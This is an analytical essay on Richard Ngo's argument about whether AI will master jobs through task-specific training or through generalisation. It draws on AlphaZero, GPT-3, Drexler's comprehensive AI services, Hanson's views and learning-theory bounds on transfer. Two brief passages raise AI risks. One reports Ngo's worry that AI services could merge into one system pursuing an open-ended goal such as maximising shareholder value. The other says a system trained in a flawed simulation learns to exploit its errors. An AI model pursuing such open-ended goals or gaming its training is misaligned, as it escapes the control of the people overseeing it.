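# Task breadth, data availability and whether AI advances by task-specific training or by generalisation

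## The claim and the terms it uses

Developers can get an AI system to do a task in two broad ways. In the task-specific approach, they train it heavily on that task, as when a chess program learns from millions of games. In the generalising approach, they train it on other things and rely on it to reuse what it learned, as when a language model trained only to predict text answers questions about a story. Many systems combine the two, and researchers disagree about how much skilled work each approach will enable AI to do. The disagreement affects forecasts of which jobs AI will take over first, and of whether the AI that does them will be a collection of separate tools or one system that does nearly everything.

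*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) sets out the case for worrying about advanced AI. Its author, Richard Ngo, is a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In the part on superintelligence, dated 28 September 2020, he makes a smaller argument about how AI will come to do different kinds of work. He argues, roughly, that training on a specific task will achieve a lot where the task supplies plenty of data, and that AI that generalises will be the first to do jobs too broad for such training.

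### How the two kinds of system learn

Ngo compares the task-specific approach (he calls it "task-based") to electricity, which is powerful and general but still needs someone to design each application. His examples are the programs that play Go, StarCraft and Dota, which learn by trial and error through reinforcement learning (RL). The system acts, a scoring rule grades the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make well-graded actions more likely. An RL environment is the simulated or instrumented task on which the system practises, together with its scoring rule.

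Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described one such program in detail. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are random. For each board position the network outputs a probability for every move, **p**, and a forecast of the final result, *v*. A search procedure plays out simulated continuations with the help of those outputs and returns a better set of move probabilities, **π**. AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply a score *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity small:

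(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The improved network plays the next games, and training continues for 700,000 rounds of adjustment, each on 4,096 positions, for a total of almost 2.9 billion positions.

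Silver and colleagues' algorithm is general, since they used it with nearly the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but they trained a separate copy for each game. Each copy is a specialist, meaning a model trained for one task or field. A generalist is a model trained across many tasks or fields.

Ngo's examples of generalisation are GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models from OpenAI. Both learned through pretraining, the first, broad stage of training, in which a model usually learns to predict parts of a very large and varied dataset. Given some text, the language model assigns probabilities to the next word, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, puts its pretraining text at 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of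 words.

In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, training it further on data from a narrower task or field, such as English sentences paired with French translations. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated that strong performance typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. They instead gave GPT-3 a written instruction, sometimes with one worked example and sometimes with as many as fitted into its input (typically 10 to 100), without changing its parameters.

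"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 for transfer, meaning improvement on one task caused by training on another, and found a good deal of it. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 71.2% with several examples, matching or beating every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up.

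Ngo overstates the case for GPT-2 when he writes that it reached state-of-the-art results on many language tasks without fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, another question-answering test, and that its CoQA score of 55 was more than 35 points behind the best system. GPT-3 still struggled on several tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. The evidence available to Ngo in September 2020 therefore showed that transfer was real and growing with model size, but still fell short of fine-tuning on many tasks.

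### The argument in steps

Two more terms make the argument easier to state. Task data are examples, simulated practice or scored attempts that come from the task itself. Task breadth is how much of the world, and how many kinds of situation, good performance on the task depends on. With those in hand, Ngo's reasoning goes like this:

1. Training directly on a task will get a long way wherever developers can gather a lot of task data.

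2. Some jobs depend on such a wide range of information that developers can neither simulate them well nor collect enough real examples.

3. Direct training for those jobs may still be possible, but only through a "herculean" research and engineering effort, perhaps with help from other task-specific AIs.

4. An AI can acquire general cognitive skills on tasks that are rich in data and then apply them to very different tasks with little further training.

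5. AI that generalises well enough to do the broad jobs will arrive well before the herculean effort becomes possible.

Conclusion: task-specific training will go far on data-rich tasks, and the broad jobs will fall first to AI that generalises from other experience.

Ngo is "confident" that task-specific training will produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalising approach does. For medicine, law and mathematics, he says only that it "may" allow developers to automate most of the tasks involved, which is less than the whole profession, and only if they can gather the right training data. His position would therefore be damaged much more if task-specific training failed in driving than if it failed in law.

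The legal example predates the report. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a blog post from January 2019, Ngo suggested that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as people do. He was responding to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, which expects collections of specialised AI services to reach superhuman performance across a wide range of tasks. In 2020 Ngo said he was sceptical of that expectation. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a document from his later debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives some support to the first premise. It starts from the observation that several "grand challenges" in AI were solved by systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

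Ngo's example of a broad job is the chief executive of a company. A CEO sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's size, location and culture, its relations with competitors and governments, and how all of that will change over decades. A developer could try to get task data by simulating the job. Simulating chess takes only the rules of the game, but simulating a CEO's job would mean reproducing a large part of the economy and the people in it, which Ngo considers "virtually impossible" at the scale that training needs.

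The other source of data is the record of real CEOs, which is far too small for reinforcement learning. Ngo judges that a developer could gather usable records from very few CEOs, and notes that reinforcement learning "often requires billions of training steps" even for much simpler tasks. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) puts AlphaZero's chess training at about 44 million games.

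Games and CEO decisions also differ in a way that Ngo does not discuss. Each of those 44 million games had a checkable outcome, meaning a result that can be scored easily and reliably, like a won game, a valid proof or a program that passes its tests. A merger has no such score, because its effects take years to appear and by then are hard to separate from everything else that happened to the company. Even a very large archive of CEO decisions might therefore be poor material for training by trial and error.

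His alternative is to train an AI on tasks that have plenty of data but may look nothing like a CEO's work. He suggests that one could train an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world, in the hope that it picks up planning and learning skills that adapt quickly to real tasks. He bases this on humans, whom evolution and childhood trained on tasks quite unlike modern jobs. Some of them still become good CEOs with little further training. He credits this mainly to abstraction, the ability to identify what different situations have in common, and applies the same reasoning to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who reshape their fields. He uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for a system that could generalise this well, reaching human level even on low-data tasks like running a company.

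The fifth premise, the expectation that such systems will arrive before anyone manages to train an AI CEO directly, matters most to the conclusion and has the least support. The human example is decent evidence that broad transfer is possible, but it doesn't show when AI will achieve it. Ngo's conclusion depends on which arrives first, but he explicitly leaves the timing of AGI out of his report and offers a judgement about the order without an estimate.

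Ngo later described the obstacle in slightly different terms. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), he named three marks of general intelligence: coping with a wide range of environments, learning from few examples, and acting coherently over long periods. He thought they belonged together because variety, scarce data and long time spans all require a system to "get more out of less", whereas in a narrow domain it can manage with memorised rules of thumb. He expected AI to do a wide range of tasks lasting minutes, hours or perhaps a day before it could do those lasting six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company.

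That makes it harder to say which property of the CEO's job is the obstacle, since the job is at once broad, short of data, slow and difficult to score. Breadth and scarcity of data don't always occur together. Predicting the next word of web text is about as broad as a task can be, and it has hundreds of billions of examples. Diagnosing a very rare disease may be narrow and have a few dozen. Cases like these are more informative about Ngo's reasoning than a comparison of driving with running a company, where the broader task also has less data.

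### A spectrum with more than one dimension

Ngo treats the two approaches as parts of a spectrum, because people divide up tasks somewhat arbitrarily. His example is AlphaZero, which trained against itself but, he writes, was tested against humans, who play in a different style. This could count as one task, chess, or as two, with AlphaZero generalising from one to the other. Either way, playing against itself and playing against humans are very similar, whereas a simulated world and a boardroom differ far more.

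The detail about human opponents is wrong for the 2017 paper, in which AlphaZero played other programs. The point still holds, and may be stronger. In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a champion program that used hand-designed features and examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. AlphaZero had never played Stockfish in training, and in 100 games it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

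One dimension of the spectrum is how much the training tasks differ from the task that matters. Brown and colleagues describe another, the amount of task data a method uses, which ranges from many thousands of examples for fine-tuning, through a few dozen or just one, to an instruction with no examples. A model can be at one end of one scale and in the middle of the other. For example, GPT-3 uses no translation data when it translates a sentence from an instruction alone, but its pretraining text came largely from the web, which contains translations. Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from its instructions or recognises a pattern from pretraining. They also searched for test questions that had leaked into the training text, and found that the leaks had minimal effect on most tests but may have inflated the results on a few.

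It is hard to verify that a model pretrained on much of the internet has had little training on a task. It is more useful to leave out part of the training data and see how much worse the system gets. If it gets much worse without the task data, it relied on task-specific training, and if it gets much worse without all the other data, it relied on transfer. Many systems will get much worse in both cases.

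### First, best and cheapest

People who argue about specialists and generalists often have different questions in mind, such as which approach reaches a given level first, which performs best in the end, or which costs least to use. These questions can have different answers. In chess, the first approach to reach a superhuman level was later surpassed. Deep Blue, built around chess knowledge that people had put in by hand, beat the human world champion in 1997. Twenty years later AlphaZero, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules, outplayed the best program of that older kind.

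Ngo's claim is about which approach succeeds first. In driving, it gains support if a system trained mostly on driving data becomes a superhuman driver before models with little such data can drive that well, and it fails if one of those models gets there first. For broad jobs, the predicted order is reversed. The claim gains support if an AI with little training in running companies matches good CEOs before any system trained directly on the job, and it fails if a system trained directly on simulated or recorded business decisions does so first. The claim is harder to test in medicine, law and mathematics, where he committed himself to little. It would count against him if developers in one of these fields had the right data, trained on it seriously, and still could not automate most of the tasks. In all of these cases, which approach succeeds first means little if only one received serious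 money and effort.

Ngo says very little about which approach is best in the end, and he allows that direct training might one day exceed human performance even at a CEO's work. Some readers will still infer the stronger claim that abundant task data gives specialists a lasting advantage. That claim gains support if specialists stay ahead on the same tests while generalists improve. It is wrong if generalists overtake them, though that would not refute the claim about which came first.

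Which is **cheapest** depends on how many tasks there are and how often each comes up. Suppose a specialist costs *s* to build for each task and *r* each time it runs. A generalist costs *G* to build once, *a* to adapt to each task and *R* each time it runs. For *n* tasks that each come up *u* times, the generalist is cheaper overall when

*G* + *n*(*a* + *uR*) < *n*(*s* + *ur*)

The cost of building a generalist is spread over all the tasks it performs, but a small specialist often costs less to run, and that saving grows with the number of uses. Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that people reuse the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many AI services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to unify them, especially if the resulting system can pick up new tasks without retraining. *Dive into Deep Learning* makes the narrower point that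 using one language model for several tasks without updating it takes less computation than fine-tuning.

The 2020 argument addresses cost only in its claim that training directly for broad jobs would take herculean effort. That claim would look wrong if a company built a competent AI manager from task data on an ordinary budget, and right if such projects kept absorbing money while general models did the work with a page of instructions. For data-rich tasks, if buyers keep paying for a specialist once a generalist performs equally well, task-specific training has a cost advantage, whichever approach reached that level first. That advantage would probably last longest for a taxi fleet, which repeats one task millions of times a day.

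## Arguments from the structure of tasks

Direct training might fail because a task is broad or because data is scarce. To separate these explanations, the table gives one task for each combination of breadth and data availability.

| | Plenty of task data | Little task data |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task** | Driving a car | Diagnosing a very rare disease |
| **Broad task** | Predicting the next word of web text | Running a company |

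### Breadth or data

Driving is narrow only by comparison, since a driver has to handle weather, roadworks and other people's mistakes, but rarely needs knowledge of unrelated subjects such as tax law. Each trip produces a record, and a company can train one system on the records of its whole fleet, so Ngo's first premise applies directly. But a fleet collects vast amounts of data on ordinary traffic and very little on unusual events, such as a child chasing a ball across an icy road, so even in driving, data is scarce for some situations.

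A very rare disease might have only thirty recorded cases. A neural network trained on them from scratch will learn little, and according to the blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, current AI models are generally much worse than people at learning from few examples. A doctor who has never seen the disease can still diagnose it, because she knows how the organs work and what similar diseases look like, and can read a description of this one. An AI would have to reuse knowledge in the same way, so the task requires generalisation even though it is narrow. Thirty cases are also too few to test an AI properly. One that recognised all thirty could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be missing up to about one patient in ten.

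Breadth by itself doesn't stop a system from learning a task directly. Predicting web text is extremely broad, since the next word can depend on chemistry, cricket or a character's mood, yet GPT-3 learned to do it through heavy training on exactly this task. A model can still score well on average while failing on the words that matter. If one word in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, a model can get all of those words wrong and barely lower its score. That's a fair reason to doubt that a model that predicts text well also has a CEO's judgement.

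In these four cases, then, the availability of data determines whether direct training works. Direct training suits driving and text prediction but looks hopeless for the rare disease and the company, even though the tasks within each pair differ enormously in breadth.

Breadth still matters indirectly, because it affects how much data is enough. Suppose the right decision for a company depends on six features (its industry, size, location, culture, competitors and regulators), each with ten possible values. There are a million combinations, so a learner that treats every combination as a separate problem needs at least a million examples. If each feature contributes separately to the right answer, a learner that exploits this has only about sixty contributions to estimate. Real companies are presumably somewhere in between, since the right way to hire depends on the strategy, which depends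 on the competitors. The amount of data needed may therefore depend more on how far a broad task breaks down into separate parts than on how broad it is.

### Practice, scores and simulation

Developers can also increase the amount of data for a task, either by collecting records of people doing it or by having the system practise. Practice requires an RL environment, which is very easy to build for chess. Driving is harder, because the behaviour of pedestrians is more difficult to simulate than the physics of a car, and good driving is more difficult to recognise than a crash.

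The amount of data sorts the four cases better than whether outcomes can be checked or how easily the task can be simulated. A genetic test may be able to check a diagnosis of the rare disease, but there are no more patients to practise on. Simulating new ones would require knowing how the disease varies from person to person, which is not known. Text prediction needs no simulator, because each prediction can be scored against the actual next word.

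Scoring matters more for how good a system can become. Mathematicians may have written only a few proofs of a given kind, but a proof-checking program can score any number of attempts, so a system can make its own practice material. In political speechwriting, by contrast, archives hold enormous numbers of speeches, but nobody can say how many votes most of them won. A system could learn from the archives to write like a typical speechwriter, but would get little guidance on how to do better. Ngo's first premise probably needs to distinguish plentiful records, which let a system imitate people, from plentiful scored practice, which gives it a way to surpass them. His example of an AI that learns from court documents how to stand in for lawyers is a case of imitation.

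Developers can also pay to turn a data-poor task into a data-rich one. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments in which models practise using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. But rehearsing many kinds of office work may teach skills that carry over to others, in which case the rehearsal would be part of how developers build a general system.

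### Many services in place of one general agent

Ngo's argument assumes that a broad job calls for a single system with broad abilities. Eric Drexler (2019) had already disputed this in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposes that collections of "comprehensive AI services" could do everything that people expect of an AGI. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary of the same title, explains a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and bounded time. Examples include a translation program and a game-playing program that acts for one game at a time.

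The collection becomes general because it can produce a service for any new task, even though no single service can do everything. AI researchers develop a system by choosing a problem, defining a space of possible solutions, writing down an objective and running an algorithm that searches for a system that meets it. Each of those steps is itself a task, so AI services can gradually take them over. Eventually there is a service that makes other services, either by training a new system or by combining existing ones when someone brings a new task.

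In a company, this might mean separate services for forecasting demand, screening job applicants, drafting speeches and checking contracts. Drexler sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, so a human CEO could keep making them, with better advice. If he's right, nobody will need an AI CEO, and Ngo's question about which approach will produce one first may never be answered.

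In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo replies that companies will remove people to become more efficient. Once a CEO can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's implementation of it, he argues, the company has no reason to keep the CEO. He expects the narrow systems then to consolidate into one system that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

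The services model also offers only limited support for task-specific training, because it restricts what a service does, whereas Ngo's distinction is about how a system is trained. Drexler argues that bounding a system's task doesn't require bounding its knowledge of the world, and he points out that translation systems already learn from open-ended collections of text. Shah notes that a superhuman translator would need a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science. Its training would therefore be close to general, even though its job was specialised. Much of the disagreement between Drexler and Ngo is thus about how companies will package AI rather than how it will learn.

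### Whether broad work comes apart

Ngo's main reply is that many complex tasks don't divide into separable subtasks. His example is the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay, or how several would share the understanding.

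He accepts that an AGI might have parts, as the brain does, but argues that people aren't clever enough to specify the best parts or the best ways for them to communicate. He concludes that a system that learns its own structure will outperform one whose structure people have to design or even understand. Shah agrees, citing computer vision and language processing, where systems that learned a whole task from input to output overtook structured ones. But he adds that structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation, so he expects Drexler's services to come before AGI, and an AGI to outperform them at most tasks once someone can build it. Shah's position favours Drexler on the question of which comes first, which is the subject of Ngo's 2020 argument.

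The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, thinks that the critics exaggerate. He says that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure, and that systems of much wider scope will need more. He compares the problem to a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms do better to make what they must coordinate tightly with their core decisions or can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Economists no longer believe that a few giant firms would naturally absorb everything, and Hanson takes this as a reason to expect many separate AI services.

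The same rule has more mixed implications for the CEO's job. Payroll and contract checking are easy to specify and to buy from outside. Strategy, senior hiring and relations with government depend on one another, and it would be difficult to write a contract for any of them alone. Hanson's comparison suggests using a single system for these interdependent tasks and separate services for the rest. That system would have a smaller role than Ngo's AI CEO, but the role would include most of what makes the job broad.

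Ngo's second reply is that services with similar needs would be cheaper to unify. He says that if the unified system can also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, it is the AGI that people were worried about rather than a service. Drexler treats the ability to learn as one more capability that a system can supply. Their disagreement is as much about words as substance, since both descriptions could fit the same machine.

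The coordinating service is a more serious problem for Drexler. It must decide which services to use on a new task and how to combine their results. Ngo argues that this requires a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and the ability to follow a plan for as long as it takes. This is in effect the CEO's job, so dividing up the work still leaves the hardest part to the coordinator. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case the dispute is again about how well tasks can be divided into separate parts.

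An AI coordinator could learn from many more outcomes than a human CEO, though, because its copies could pool their experience. Drexler uses self-driving cars to show how much developers gain from such pooling. A thousand copies of a coordinator, each working for a different customer, could likewise contribute to one training set, although the outcomes would still be slow to arrive and hard to score.

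Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on Shah's summary, asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, which is a harder test case than running a company. There is very little training data, and past cases may not carry over to new technologies or new social situations. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but such a system could also replace many of the separate services. Shah admitted that he could not explain how to build the forecaster. He was relying on the general trend of AI doing increasingly complex tasks, and he suggested that good simulators, pooled data and trying many designs might make up for weak explicit reasoning. Wei Dai's example is good evidence that the services model needs to explain how it would handle tasks that are both broad and short of data, which Shah did not do in this exchange.

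Ngo was nevertheless broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services will be able to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs significantly before there is a single superhuman AGI. He thought this could happen, for instance, if deep learning kept succeeding on tasks with plenty of data but did not learn to reason in general ways. His examples were lawyers and self-driving cars. If the pattern held across most professions, he thought, society might change massively before AI became dangerous in the way he feared.

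This is compatible with his 2020 conclusion about broad jobs, though the two seem opposed. In 2019 he used "AGI" to mean one system at least as good as any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. His 2020 definition only requires human-level performance, including on tasks with little data, so AGI in that sense could arrive much earlier. The word "most" in his claim about difficult jobs also allows for exceptions such as the CEO. Still, the concession shows how much he thought the task-specific approach might achieve before general systems mattered.

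### Narrow AIs that train other narrow AIs

Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, objected to the 2020 argument with a point similar to Drexler's service for making services. He argued that narrow AIs could build simulations and train other narrow AIs quickly. Ngo had already accepted that task-specific AIs might help with the "herculean" effort of training an AI CEO directly, so Gleave's objection is mostly about timing. With enough help, direct training might become easy enough to succeed before any general system does.

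Ngo replied by distinguishing copied knowledge from good training set-ups. Copying knowledge takes very little effort. Once one system can read a balance sheet, its developer can duplicate it or build its parameters into another system. A set-up for training an AI CEO is harder to create because someone has to decide what the simulated company contains, how its customers react and what counts as success. Having a hundred competent narrow AIs doesn't automatically settle those questions.

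Gleave replied by comparing human time with computing time. Training set-ups take a long time when people have to design, test and repair them by hand. If AIs do most of that work, the developer mainly needs computing time, which is much easier to buy in bulk than the time of skilled engineers. Work that would take a large team a decade might then take a small fraction of that time.

Gleave is probably right where engineering labour is the main constraint. A simulated warehouse or a practice version of an accounting program mostly needs someone to write the code, and developers can check the result against the real thing. The larger difficulty in simulating an economy is that nobody knows how customers, rivals and governments would respond to an unusual decision. Faster programming doesn't provide that knowledge, and a system that practises in an inaccurate simulation will learn to exploit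 the simulation's errors.

Correcting the simulation against real companies takes calendar time. If a decision needs three years to show its effects, ten successive rounds of correction take thirty years, however cheap computing becomes. Running trials in a thousand companies at once gives more results per round but doesn't shorten the rounds. The AI that builds the simulation could perhaps work out the right corrections from economics, history and psychology without waiting, but it would then already be generalising in the way Ngo had in mind. Gleave's objection therefore weakens Ngo's fifth premise for jobs of moderate breadth but leaves it mostly intact for the job of CEO.

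### Whether narrow systems take the profitable work first

A commercial argument leads to a stronger conclusion than Gleave's. It holds that by the time a general system arrives, narrow ones will already be doing the profitable work, so there will be little reason to buy or even finish the general one. Training a system for one job takes less time and computation than training a general system that eventually learns that job among others. Developers used to need a lot of skilled labour to prepare the data and choose the settings for each new narrow system, but software increasingly does this for them. Narrow systems are also easier to test, so cautious owners will trust them sooner. Each one starts earning money in its own field as soon as it works.

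The last step is the weakest. Being first in a market gives a seller some protection, but customers will still switch if a general system does the work better or more cheaply. It might well be cheaper, because a developer can set it up for a new job with written instructions and because knowledge from one task can make it more reliable on another. The trust that narrow systems earn through testing is an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences, and it could last for years in fields such as medicine, but it matters less for tasks like drafting emails.

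The argument also leaves out tasks that are too small to automate individually but valuable in total. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 tasks, each worth $50,000 to automate, and that a specialist system for any one of them costs $200,000. Nobody would build the specialists. A general system that cost $100 million to develop and $10,000 to adapt to each task would cost $200 million in total and produce $500 million of value. Narrow systems could therefore take all the large markets and still leave a strong commercial case for a general one. Ngo could accept most of the argument for narrow systems in data-rich work, where he expects task-specific training to go far anyway. It would threaten his view of broad jobs only if the success of narrow systems stopped investors from paying for general ones.

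### Progress in many small pieces

Hanson's deeper reason for doubting that general systems will matter so much comes from the tools people already have. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he argues that in industry, education and the knowledge companies rely on, a few tools are very general, but most of the total value comes from the far larger number of specific ones. He expects intelligence to follow the same pattern. He thinks human brains are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task.

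He says something similar about innovation, which he thinks consists mostly of small improvements. Even big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives, for instance, have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and the gap between highly cited papers and ordinary ones is much the same in every academic field. He accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a large step, but considers it in line with other large steps over seventy years of computing.

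These two claims affect Ngo's conclusion differently. Hanson distinguishes the size of innovations from the range of tasks that one system performs, which is Drexler's subject. Whether progress is steady or sudden, it could lead to a single system that does nearly everything or to many separate tools. Ngo's conclusion requires a system that generalises well but not a sudden leap, so the evidence from locomotives and citations does little to weaken it. Hanson's claim about the value of specific tools would weaken it much more, if that claim holds for AI.

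The best reply to that claim is that the same few abilities may limit how well AI does almost every job. Nearly all skilled work, for example, requires learning from what other people say and write. An AI that is somewhat below human level at this will fail at most jobs, but it may succeed at many of them soon after it reaches human level. So the number of jobs that AI can do could jump even if the abilities improve gradually.

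Hanson's own account of human evolution fits this reply well. He thinks that people differ from chimpanzees mainly through modest improvements in watching, copying and communicating, which together crossed a threshold that allowed culture to accumulate. He takes this as evidence against a fundamental redesign of the brain, and it may be, but it is also an example of small gains in a few shared abilities making a very wide range of tasks possible.

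Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He proposed experiments that separately vary a system's overall design and the effort put into it. A design that improves performance by 10% is worth having but changes little, while one that improves it by a factor of 100 could let one project leap ahead of the others.

GPT-3 appeared the following year. It was largely a much bigger version of an existing design, which fits Hanson's picture of gradual innovation, but its ability to handle many language tasks without a separate tool for each fits rather poorly with his picture of intelligence.

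## Learning theory: how much task data makes earlier training unnecessary

A learner that already knows something relevant needs fewer examples of a new task, but this knowledge helps less as examples accumulate. For the company described by six features, a learner that knows each feature contributes separately has to estimate about sixty numbers instead of a million. That knowledge makes little difference once the learner has several million examples.

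Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, use a case in which one can calculate the handicap of starting from nothing. The task is to sort points into two groups divided by a flat boundary, and each point has *d* features. If a method has no built-in preference for any direction and sees *n* examples, with *n* below *d*, its error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

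(1/π) · (√((*d* − *n*)/*d*) − √(ln(1/δ)/*d*))

With 10,000 features and 95% confidence, the method gets at least 30% of cases wrong after 500 examples, 22% after 5,000 and about 10% after 9,000. Guessing would get 50% wrong. A learner given in advance the ten combinations of features that mattered would need only comfortably more than ten examples.

Developers often have plenty of data from a related task and a little from the task itself. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) derived limits on what any classifier can achieve with given amounts of each, and found that they depend on a "transfer exponent", which measures the discrepancy between the two tasks. *Help Me Help You* (2024) gives a simpler result for linear regression, in which a learner fits a weighted sum of *d* features. Leaving out constant factors, the error is

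min { *d*/*n* , λ · *d*/*m* + *b* }

Here *n* is the number of examples from the task and *m* the number from the related task. λ is larger when the related data cover the wrong parts of the problem, and *b* is the error that remains when a perfect solution to the related task is applied to this one. More related data can't reduce *b*, so even an unlimited amount stops helping once *n* exceeds *d*/*b*. With *d* = 1,000 features, that takes roughly 100,000 examples of the task if *b* is 0.01, but only 10,000 if *b* is 0.1.

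### Sharing the cost across tasks

A generalist can spread the cost of learning whatever its tasks have in common. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) analyses a network in which *T* tasks share a representation, meaning layers that turn raw input into useful features, while each task has a small output network of its own. If the representation has *W_R* parameters and each output network has *W_O*, learning the tasks together cuts the examples needed per task by a factor of about

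(*W_O* + *W_R*) / (*W_O* + *W_R*/*T*)

With a million shared parameters and a thousand for each task, the saving in data is 91-fold for 100 tasks and 910-fold for 10,000, and it cannot exceed 1,001-fold however many tasks there are. If each task's output network had as many parameters as the shared representation, the saving could not exceed twofold.

Maurer and colleagues prove a more general bound. A developer has *T* tasks with *n* examples each, and picks the shared representation and the separate predictors that fit all the data best. For many common kinds of model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error exceeds the best that such a model could achieve by at most about

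*A*/√(*nT*) + *B*/√*n* + √(8 ln(4/δ)/(*nT*))

*A*/√(*nT*) is the error from learning the representation, and *A* grows with the variety of representations the model could have learned. Examples from every task reduce this error, so it falls towards zero as tasks are added, even if each has few examples. *B*/√*n* is the error from learning each task's own predictor, and only more examples of that task reduce it. The remaining term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

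The bound holds even for unrelated tasks, but it is then of little use, because even the best shared representation performs poorly on them. For a task outside the training set, Maurer and colleagues need the stronger assumption that the new task and the training tasks are random draws from the same "environment". The part of the bound due to learning the representation then falls only with the number of tasks, as *A*/√*T*. This result gives no guarantee for Ngo's suggestion of training an agent in a simulated world and then giving it a company to run, since the simulated tasks and the CEO's job are hardly random draws from the same source.

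The guarantees are also very loose, because they give numbers of tasks that are sufficient but not necessary. If ten combinations of features matter out of 10,000, Maurer and colleagues' condition requires many more than a million tasks. *Learning Model Bias* has a similar condition for new tasks, which requires about 230 million tasks, before constant factors, for a million shared parameters and a tolerance of 0.1. The bounds are better evidence for how the data needed divides between shared and separate learning than for how many tasks a developer needs.

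*Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, the method behind Ngo's game-playing examples. The term in the error bound for learning the representation again approaches zero as tasks are added. But the representation must be large enough to serve all the tasks, which increases another term in the bound.

### An exchange rate between text and code

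Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much task data earlier training can replace. Their task was predicting code in the programming language Python. They trained some language models on Python alone, pretrained others on ordinary text before fine-tuning them on Python, and pretrained a further group on an equal mix of text and code in other languages. For each pretrained model, they then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, *D_T*. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

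*D_T* = *k* · *D_F*^α · *N*^β

*D_F* is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For models pretrained on text, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Since α is well below 1, ten times as much Python raises *D_T* only about 1.5 times, so pretraining's share of the total shrinks.

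Setting *D_T* equal to *D_F* gives the point at which pretraining and task data contribute equally:

*D_F* = (*k* · *N*^β)^(1/(1 − α))

The table applies both formulas to three sizes of model. All amounts of data are in characters.

| Parameters | *D_T* for 300,000 of Python | *D_T* for 10 billion of Python | *D_T* equals *D_F* at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 84 million | 0.55 billion | 0.29 billion |
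| 100 million | 200 million | 1.3 billion | 0.84 billion |
| 1 billion | 480 million | 3.2 billion | 2.4 billion |

When the task data is 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel or thirty detailed case reports on a rare disease, pretraining on text helps the model with 100 million parameters as much as about 670 times that amount of additional Python would. When the task data is 10 billion characters, pretraining helps only as much as 13% more Python would. The amount of Python at which pretraining and task data contribute equally grows roughly as *N*^0.46, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needs almost three times as much Python to reach that point.

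Hernandez and colleagues fitted the formula to cases where *D_F* was at most a tenth of the data a model needs to get 99% of the performance that unlimited Python would give. In those cases *D_T* is much larger than *D_F*. With more Python the fit broke down, though less badly for models pretrained on text alone. The crossing points lie outside the fitted range, so they are extrapolations. The formula is rough even within that range. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a multiplier of about 470, while the researchers' plotted example shows about 1,000.

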